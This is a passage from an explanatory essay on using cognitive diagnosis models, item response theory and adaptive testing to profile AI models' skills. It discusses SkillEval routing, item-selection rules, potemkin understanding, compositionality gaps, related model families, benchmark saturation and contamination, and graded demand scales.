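SkillEval's lead of about four percentage points over the best single AI model is 78 more right answers. About 44 of them are in MATH, which supplies only 264 of the items. The AI model with the best training score solves only 37.5 percent of the MATH items, while the top AI model by one-ability IRT solves 53.0 percent. Using the top IRT model for MATH and the model with the best training score for everything else would give 63.7 percent overall and achieve about half of SkillEval's gain without skill profiles. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight because it uses the test results to choose the pair.

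Routing can also save money. When SkillEval picked the cheapest AI model with a predicted chance of success above 80 percent, it matched the accuracy of the best single AI model with a quarter of the computation. With a threshold of 95 percent, it was 3.7 points more accurate than the best single model at 37 percent of the cost.

A more recent paper, *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White et al., 2026), tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions, including coding, mathematics and office work. None did better than choosing at random between two well-chosen AI models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost. The paper also found too little specialization among 26 recent AI models for a router to exploit.

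These routers don't use cognitive diagnosis, so the result doesn't directly test SkillEval. But Arda and colleagues compared their savings only with those from two other trained routers, not with a random mix of two good AI models. Their 3,811 candidate models, from a collection published in 2025, may also be more specialized than the leading AI models of 2026.

The "new" items in all these tests came from the same five benchmarks as the training data. Arda and colleagues also trained SkillEval on only MATH, BBH and GPQA, then tested it on the other two, MuSR and IFEval. The AUC on the new items from both benchmarks combined was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. On MuSR, whose puzzles resemble some in BBH, routing matched the best single AI model (47.0 against 46.7 percent). On IFEval, routing got 41.0 percent right, which is less than random choice (43.7) and far below the best single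 model (73.1).

One reason is that the training data had no items for 14 of the skills in IFEval, so their levels were never estimated. But only 23 percent of the IFEval items require any of those skills. The rest should have been predictable if a skill learned on one benchmark carried over to another. Arda and colleagues advise including the target benchmark in the training data, so developers can't yet use SkillEval to predict how an AI model will do on an unfamiliar kind of task.

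### Choosing the next question

Skill profiles could also make tests shorter. In *computerized adaptive testing*, a program chooses each question based on the answers so far. When a test measures a single ability, the program usually picks a question whose difficulty is close to the current ability estimate. Yes-or-no skills have no scale for matching difficulty to ability, so the program instead picks the question whose answer would best distinguish between the profiles that are still plausible.

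Cheng (2009), in *When Cognitive Diagnosis Meets Computerized Adaptive Testing*, proposed new rules for this and compared them with random selection and two earlier rules. One of hers gives each unused item j the value

V_j = Σ_c π_c · Σ_x P(x | α̂) · log(P(x | α̂) / P(x | α_c))

Here α̂ is the examinee's most probable profile so far, π_c is the current probability of profile c, and x is the possible answer, 0 or 1. The inner sum is the *Kullback-Leibler information*, which measures how strongly the answer would favour α̂ over profile c, on average, if α̂ were correct. Weighting by π_c makes the more probable alternatives to α̂ count more. *New Item Selection Methods for Cognitive Diagnosis Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Kaplan, de la Torre and Barrada, 2015) reports that this weighting gave more accurate results in Cheng's simulations than the unweighted version.

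Suppose a DINA model has a slip of 0.1, a guess of 0.2 and four equally common skill profiles. After a pupil solves an item that requires skill A, the profiles "A only" and "both skills" each have a probability of 41 percent, and the other two have 9 percent each. The table gives the value of three possible next items.

| Next item requires | If α̂ is "A only" | If α̂ is "both skills" | Averaged over all profiles |
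|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| A and B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

We would learn least from another item on A, because we are already fairly sure the pupil has that skill. But the choice between the other two items depends on which of the tied profiles the program takes as α̂. Kaplan and colleagues point out this weakness of relying on a single best guess early in a test. Their modified rule, shown in the last column, averages over all the profiles and picks the item on B. They also tried the discrimination index that de la Torre and Chiu use to correct Q-matrices. In simulations, both alternatives classified examinees more accurately than Cheng's rule or needed fewer items, and the discrimination index was the fastest to compute.

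*Bayesian Active Questionnaire Design for Cause-of-Death Assignment Using Verbal Autopsies* (2023) uses a similar rule outside school testing, to choose questions in interviews about how a person died.

SkillEval uses a simpler rule for AI models. It gives priority to items that the model has about a 50 percent chance of solving and to items that require several skills. Arda and colleagues start from the average profile of 3,048 AI models and update it after each answer. They also use the correlations between skills, so an answer about algebra can change the estimate for geometry. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in predicting the five benchmark scores of 200 other AI models.

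| Answers used | SkillEval, random items | SkillEval, chosen items | Simple percentages, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 21.7 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Twenty chosen answers are as good as 100 random ones, which is a useful saving if each answer is expensive. Simple percentages do badly at first because 20 random items include only one or two from some benchmarks. If a benchmark has no items in the sample, the method uses the average profile instead. With 500 answers, simple percentages do almost as well.

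With all 7,618 answers, SkillEval's error is still 4.2 points. Judging from the number of items, simple percentages based on the same answers should be off by only about 3 points if the test items are a random sample from each benchmark. SkillEval is therefore useful when answers are scarce, but simple percentages would probably be more accurate for someone who already has thousands of answers.

Twenty answers also tell us much less about individual skills than about benchmark scores. Skill levels estimated from 20 chosen answers correlate at 0.42 with those estimated from all the answers, and using 500 raises the correlation only to 0.66. A short adaptive test can therefore roughly rank a new AI model against the others, but can't provide a reliable list of 100 strengths and weaknesses.

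If a single score is enough, ordinary IRT can shorten a test even more. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, tested 38 AI models with a bank of 2,815 medical questions. An adaptive test that measured one ability needed 37 questions on average, and its results correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. Tests of the same length with randomly chosen questions underestimated the strongest AI models because they contained too few hard questions.

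The study also reports that the short test ranked all 38 AI models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This is hard to believe, since several models next to each other in the ranking differ by 0.01 or less on the ability scale, while the short test's standard error was about 0.3. The reduction in the number of questions does not depend on that claim.

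## Does a skill profile mean the same for an AI model as for a student?

When Ben solves 7 3/5 − 4/5, his teacher expects him to borrow correctly with other numbers and in a word problem too. Her expectation goes beyond what his answer shows, but long experience with pupils supports it. There is much less experience with AI models, and a profile that predicts answers to more questions from the same benchmark doesn't make up for that lack.

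### Tests built around human mistakes

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. The argument runs like this:

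1. An interpretation of a concept sorts all possible examples and definitions into valid and invalid ones. Only one interpretation is correct.
2. People hold only a small number of the possible interpretations.
3. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation. A person who passes it therefore understands the concept.
4. An AI model may have an interpretation that no person holds. It could then pass the keystone and still get the concept wrong elsewhere.

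Mancoridis and colleagues call the last case *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only facades. Tatsuoka's rule space method relies on a similar idea, but her wrong rules came from pupils, and items that reveal pupils' mistakes may not reveal a language model's. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that human tests are calibrated on a human population and can lose their validity outside it.

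To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven AI models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94 percent of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified about 28 percent of the examples (guessing would misclassify 50 percent) and failed about 40 percent of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they did not.

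The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the experiment has no human comparison. It also criticizes the paper for doubling its published rates. The paper does double the classification rates, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. But the post halves the other rates too, although the paper describes this scaling only for tasks where guessing succeeds half the time.

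The more serious problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, although they give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They did check whether giving a correct definition was too weak a test of understanding. When they also required some correct classifications, the models' later performance improved only modestly.

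In a second experiment, AI models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. The answer, the grade or both were wrong about 31 percent of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. One such error doesn't prove that a model misunderstands the concept, because it may be a slip in DINA's sense.

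Newer models still give inconsistent answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept, but 0.60 when judging lists of examples they had written. Consistency does not prove understanding, however. The more consistent models repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, although ten models is a small sample for this comparison.

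A model's stated plans largely carry over into its actions. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), AI agents planned and ran experiments in simulated laboratories. Decisions they had stated in full beforehand earned 87 percent of the possible score, and decisions they had not mentioned still earned 62 percent. Grading only the plans would have missed much of what the agents could do.

A diagnostic model can allow for a gap between knowing and applying by treating them as separate skills, but the test then needs items for both. Existing benchmarks often don't have both kinds. In *KLEAR* (2026), 61 percent of 7,340 benchmark questions required only recall. Failures to apply knowledge made up 21 percent of the wrong answers on the recall-only questions and 44 percent on the questions that demanded the most application. The questions also differed in the knowledge they required, so the comparison doesn't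 isolate the effect of application.

### Knowing the parts but not the whole

To answer "In what year was the author of this book born?", a model must identify the author and then recall the year. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3 family often failed such two-step questions although they could answer each step separately. They called this the *compositionality gap*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the share of questions for which a model answers both steps correctly but still gets the full question wrong, and finds the gap in newer models too.

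Pupils have the same difficulty, as Koedinger and McLaughlin's algebra problems showed, but the causes may differ. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. According to research reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the model identifies the author in the lower layers and uses the result to look up the year in the upper layers. If it identifies the author too late, too few layers may remain to look up the year. When researchers fed a late result back into an earlier layer, the model correctly answered up to 66 percent of the questions it had failed.

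If a model writes down the author's name, it can process the name from the first layer again, so whether an AI model "has" the skill of combining may depend on whether the test lets it write out its steps.

Making models larger doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models of every tested size learned single facts almost perfectly but answered two-step questions at chance level for a group held out from training on such questions. The gaps were much smaller in other tests. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed at most 18 percent of two-step questions despite getting both parts right. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that such failures vary across domains and settings.

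These results test only half of DINA's rule, the assumption that examinees with every required skill succeed unless they slip. A gap of 18 percent implies a slip probability of at least 0.18, which is unremarkable compared with the slips in the fraction test. If answers to two-step questions are no more accurate than chance, the Q-matrix needs a separate skill for combining the steps.

The other half of the claim is that having only one of two required skills is no better than having neither. Testing this requires examinees who are strong in one skill and weak in the other. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong et al., 2025) compared 17 AI models' scores on single abilities with their scores on tasks that combine two. Of the 58 scores on combined tasks, 38 were lower than both single-ability scores, and the other 20 fell between the two but closer to the weaker one.

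Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of tasks for one ability and 60 percent for the other. If strength in one made up for weakness in the other, we might expect about 70 percent on combined tasks. If combined tasks required both abilities and each could fail independently, as in the NIDA model, we would expect 48 percent. The 38 low scores look more like the second case.

But the combined tasks may be harder in themselves. *Law of the Weakest Link* uses 1,400 prompts, 100 for each of seven abilities and each of seven pairs of abilities, so the scores for single abilities and for pairs come from different prompts. The results are evidence against full compensation, but they don't show that a model with one skill does as badly as a model with neither.

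*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, because models answered the same questions separately and as steps in a longer task that mixed skills. Every leading model's accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percent in the longer tasks. Such losses compound when every step must be correct. If a model's accuracy per step falls from 95 to 90 percent and errors are independent, its chance of getting ten steps right falls from 60 to 35 percent.

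This supports using DINA for multi-step mathematics, as *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* does, but it supports using NIDA at least as well. A model may also have learned the answer to a two-step question directly, without being able to do one of the steps, and DINA would have to count its correct answer as a guess.

### Are skills ordered as they are in pupils?

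Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced *knowledge space theory* in 1985. It describes a learner by the set of items they have mastered, called a *knowledge state*. As in the attribute hierarchy method, prerequisites rule out some sets. The valid states form the *knowledge space*.

The theory is useful for teaching because it shows which items a learner is ready for next. *Exploration Space Theory* (2026) describes a probabilistic version in which every item has two error rates, much like slip and guess.

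In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) checked whether eight AI models follow such an order. They used 4,118 mathematics questions from a data set that contains answers from 18,066 students. GPT-4.1-mini matched each question to concepts in New York State's mathematics standards, and the prerequisites among these concepts determined which questions should come before others. Each question had an average of 16 prerequisite questions. The table shows how many of the prerequisites examinees also solved for the questions they solved.

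| Examinee | All questions solved | Prerequisites solved | Solved questions with every prerequisite solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 80% | 94% | 73% |
| Qwen3-80B | 93% | 94% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 85% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 86% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 64% | 13% |

The first two columns show the clearest difference. Students solved 80 percent of all questions but 94 percent of the prerequisites of questions they had solved. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap is only about one percentage point. Basic questions seem easier than other questions for students, but hardly easier for Claude.

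The last column, which Cui and colleagues emphasize, may exaggerate the difference. Students and Qwen3-80B solved the same share of prerequisites, so the gap in that column must come from something else, possibly the number of prerequisites. An examinee with an independent 94 percent chance of solving each prerequisite solves all of them 73 percent of the time if there are five, but only 37 percent of the time if there are 16. The AI models answered every question, while students' accuracy covers only the questions they attempted. If students' prerequisites were also counted only when attempted, students had fewer chances to fail one.

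The labels are another source of error, since only 79 percent of a sample of 400 were correct. But when Cui and colleagues used only questions with correct labels, the difference remained, with 82 percent for students and 56 percent for Qwen3-80B.

They also tested whether showing a model three worked prerequisite questions would help it more than other examples. The prerequisites changed the accuracy of the three Qwen models by −0.6 to +0.7 percentage points, and questions on the same skill or with similar wording helped more. This is weaker evidence, because a model that already knows the prerequisites has little to gain from seeing them again.

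If AI models have an order of their own, a stronger model should solve nearly everything that a weaker one solves. Cui and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means that the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does. As a pair, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.38. GPT-4.1-mini solved about 91 percent of the questions that Claude solved, compared with the 85 percent expected by chance.

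The comparison with students is unfair because their almost complete overlap was measured between groups. Cui and colleagues divided the students into three ability groups and counted a question as known if more than half of a group solved it. A question that most weak students solve will almost always be one that most strong students solve too, so the groups overlap much more than two individual students would.

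The results are still a good reason not to impose a school hierarchy on AI models. If a diagnostic model assumes that anyone who can multiply can also add, it has to treat addition errors by an AI model that can multiply as slips, even if they reflect a real weakness.

### Thousands of examinees from a few families

Diagnostic models usually treat examinees as independent members of a population. Pupils in one class share a teacher, but two fine-tuned variants of the same base model share almost all their training. Developers have published many such variants, so the 2,765 AI models in the DINA study are much less varied than 2,765 pupils would be.

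Statisticians often estimate the effective number of independent examinees as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of examinees, m is the size of each family, and ρ is the correlation within a family. If the 2,765 AI models belonged to 30 equally large families with a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 59 independent models. The problem resembles counting every pupil in the fraction test four times, except that the copies here are not exact.

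If the slips, guesses, class sizes and Q-matrix are already known, this dependence between related models does little harm to the diagnosis of a single AI model. It matters much more when researchers estimate them from the answers. If a base model has trouble with matrix notation and hundreds of its descendants fail the same items, an algorithm may find a "skill" that mostly shows which models belong to that family.

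Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which compares 53 AI models from 31 families. To calculate the uncertainty of their results, they resampled whole families instead of individual models. Researchers could test a Q-matrix similarly, by estimating it without one family and checking whether it predicts that family's answers.

Models from different families may also be dependent. Cui and colleagues suggest that open models overlap more than closed ones because they share training data. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite studies in which leading AI models often made the same mistakes.

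### One general factor

A skill profile adds little to a total score if AI models that are good at one thing are usually good at everything else. Early evidence suggested some separation between abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

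Desai and colleagues tested a similar separation on 56 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one Rasch model with a shared ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then used both to predict hidden answers. Separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. A reasoning benchmark was therefore no easier to separate from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark.

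The method can detect a large difference. Some benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, while others test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, modeling separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Burnell and colleagues, because three factors can be distinct and still strongly correlated. A general factor also depends on which models researchers include. The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. If we tested six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together, nearly all their skills would correlate, even though two sixteen-year-olds might have very different strengths.

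When a general factor dominates, particular models can therefore still have specific weaknesses, but researchers have to show that a profile captures more than general strength. SkillEval's profiles added almost no information beyond accuracy on existing subtasks.

### Prompts, repeated answers and memorized items

Two benchmarks can also rank AI models similarly because they ask questions in the same way. Desai and colleagues found that sharing an answer format, such as multiple choice, mattered about twice as much to this similarity as testing the same concept. A skill estimated from multiple-choice items may therefore partly reflect how well a model handles that format.

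Labels can also be wrong. In an item like those in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. In the study, ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks.

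AI models also generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve an item once and fail it the next time. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times, on average 92 percent of a test's outcomes matched its most common outcome. This variation is a problem for a profile based on single answers, but researchers can repeat an item with an AI model more easily than with a pupil, because the model can start afresh each time without remembering earlier attempts. They can use the repeats to estimate how much of an apparent slip is random, but not to tell whether the item is badly written or the Q-matrix is wrong.

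Training on the test items, known as *contamination*, is more harmful because it makes missing skills look mastered. Suppose that ten items each require only skill A, with a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, and that half of all models have the skill. DINA credits a model with the skill if it solves at least six items. A model without the skill has less than a 1 percent chance of doing so. If that model has a 40 percent chance of having memorized each answer, its chance of solving an item rises from 20 to 52 percent, and its chance of being credited with the skill rises to 43 percent.

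To solve this problem, researchers need new or private items, not more items from the same source. Examples include the medical question bank used earlier and the recent competition poems that Mancoridis and colleagues collected.

### Items that every model solves

An item provides evidence about a skill only if models with and without the skill have different chances of solving it. In the earlier example with a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, a right answer added 1.50 to the log-odds that a model had the skill. If models with the skill solve an item 99 percent of the time and the others 95 percent, a right answer adds only 0.04. About 36 such answers would be needed to match one from the first item. If every model solves the item, we can't tell from the answers whether all of them have the skill or the item doesn't require it.

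A benchmark is *saturated* when this is true of most of its items, or when nearly all the models compared have similarly high scores. Desai and colleagues excluded four of their 56 benchmarks because the best and the median model had almost the same score. Mancoridis and Hitzig describe MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and BBH as saturated. BBH supplied most of the new items in SkillEval's tests. Their ten models also solved an average of 90 percent of the medical exam questions on each concept.

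Saturation is a particular problem for DINA because DINA needs single-skill items, which are often the easiest. If every model solves these but many fail items that combine the same skills, DINA can only classify the failures as slips. The models then differ in something missing from the Q-matrix, such as the ability to combine skills or to keep track of a long calculation. Adding harder items helps only if researchers also work out what makes them hard.

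### Graded demands instead of yes or no

A Q-matrix has the same entry, 1, for an item that requires a little algebra and an item that requires a lot. *Demand scales* record how much of each ability an item requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues describe 18 such scales, including several for reasoning and for specialist knowledge. A language model rates each item on every scale. An AI model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success.

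Because the levels have written descriptions, what the abilities mean doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas DINA's threshold for mastery can move when the population changes. The scales also leave room for harder items, so a stronger model need not receive the same all-ones profile as a weaker model.

*Measurement layouts*, which John Burden and colleagues introduced in 2023, specify how an item's demands and an examinee's abilities combine. Suppose an agent in a simulated arena has to find food hidden behind a wall. A simple layout might be

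P(success) = σ(navigation − distance) · σ(memory − time hidden)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and all four quantities are on suitable scales. If the agent fails whenever the food is far away, even when it is visible, navigation is the likely problem. If it finds distant food but fails when the food has been hidden for a long time, the problem is probably memory. This works for a single agent, so it avoids the problem of related examinees. Burden and colleagues tried the approach on 68 entries in a competition for such agents and on 30 artificial agents.

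The two methods serve different purposes. Layouts use a theory of the task to explain why an agent fails, which is easier to do for a simple arena than for a bar exam. Demand scales apply to a wider range of questions. Zhou and colleagues used ratings on these scales to predict 15 language models' answers. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, they found that the ratings worked better than predictors based on text embeddings.

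Graded skill levels alone do not ensure this kind of transfer. The skill levels that Zhang and colleagues estimated carried over from one mathematics benchmark to another, but those in *SkillEval* did not carry over from mathematics, puzzles and science to long stories and instructions. Demand scales may transfer better because every item is rated on the same 18 scales, but testing this would require comparing the two approaches on the same models and hidden items.

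Demand ratings can also reflect human ideas of difficulty that don't apply to AI models. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 fails basic school questions almost as often as advanced ones, a scale based on grade levels will predict its answers poorly. Researchers can check each scale by testing whether a model's success rate falls as the demand rises.
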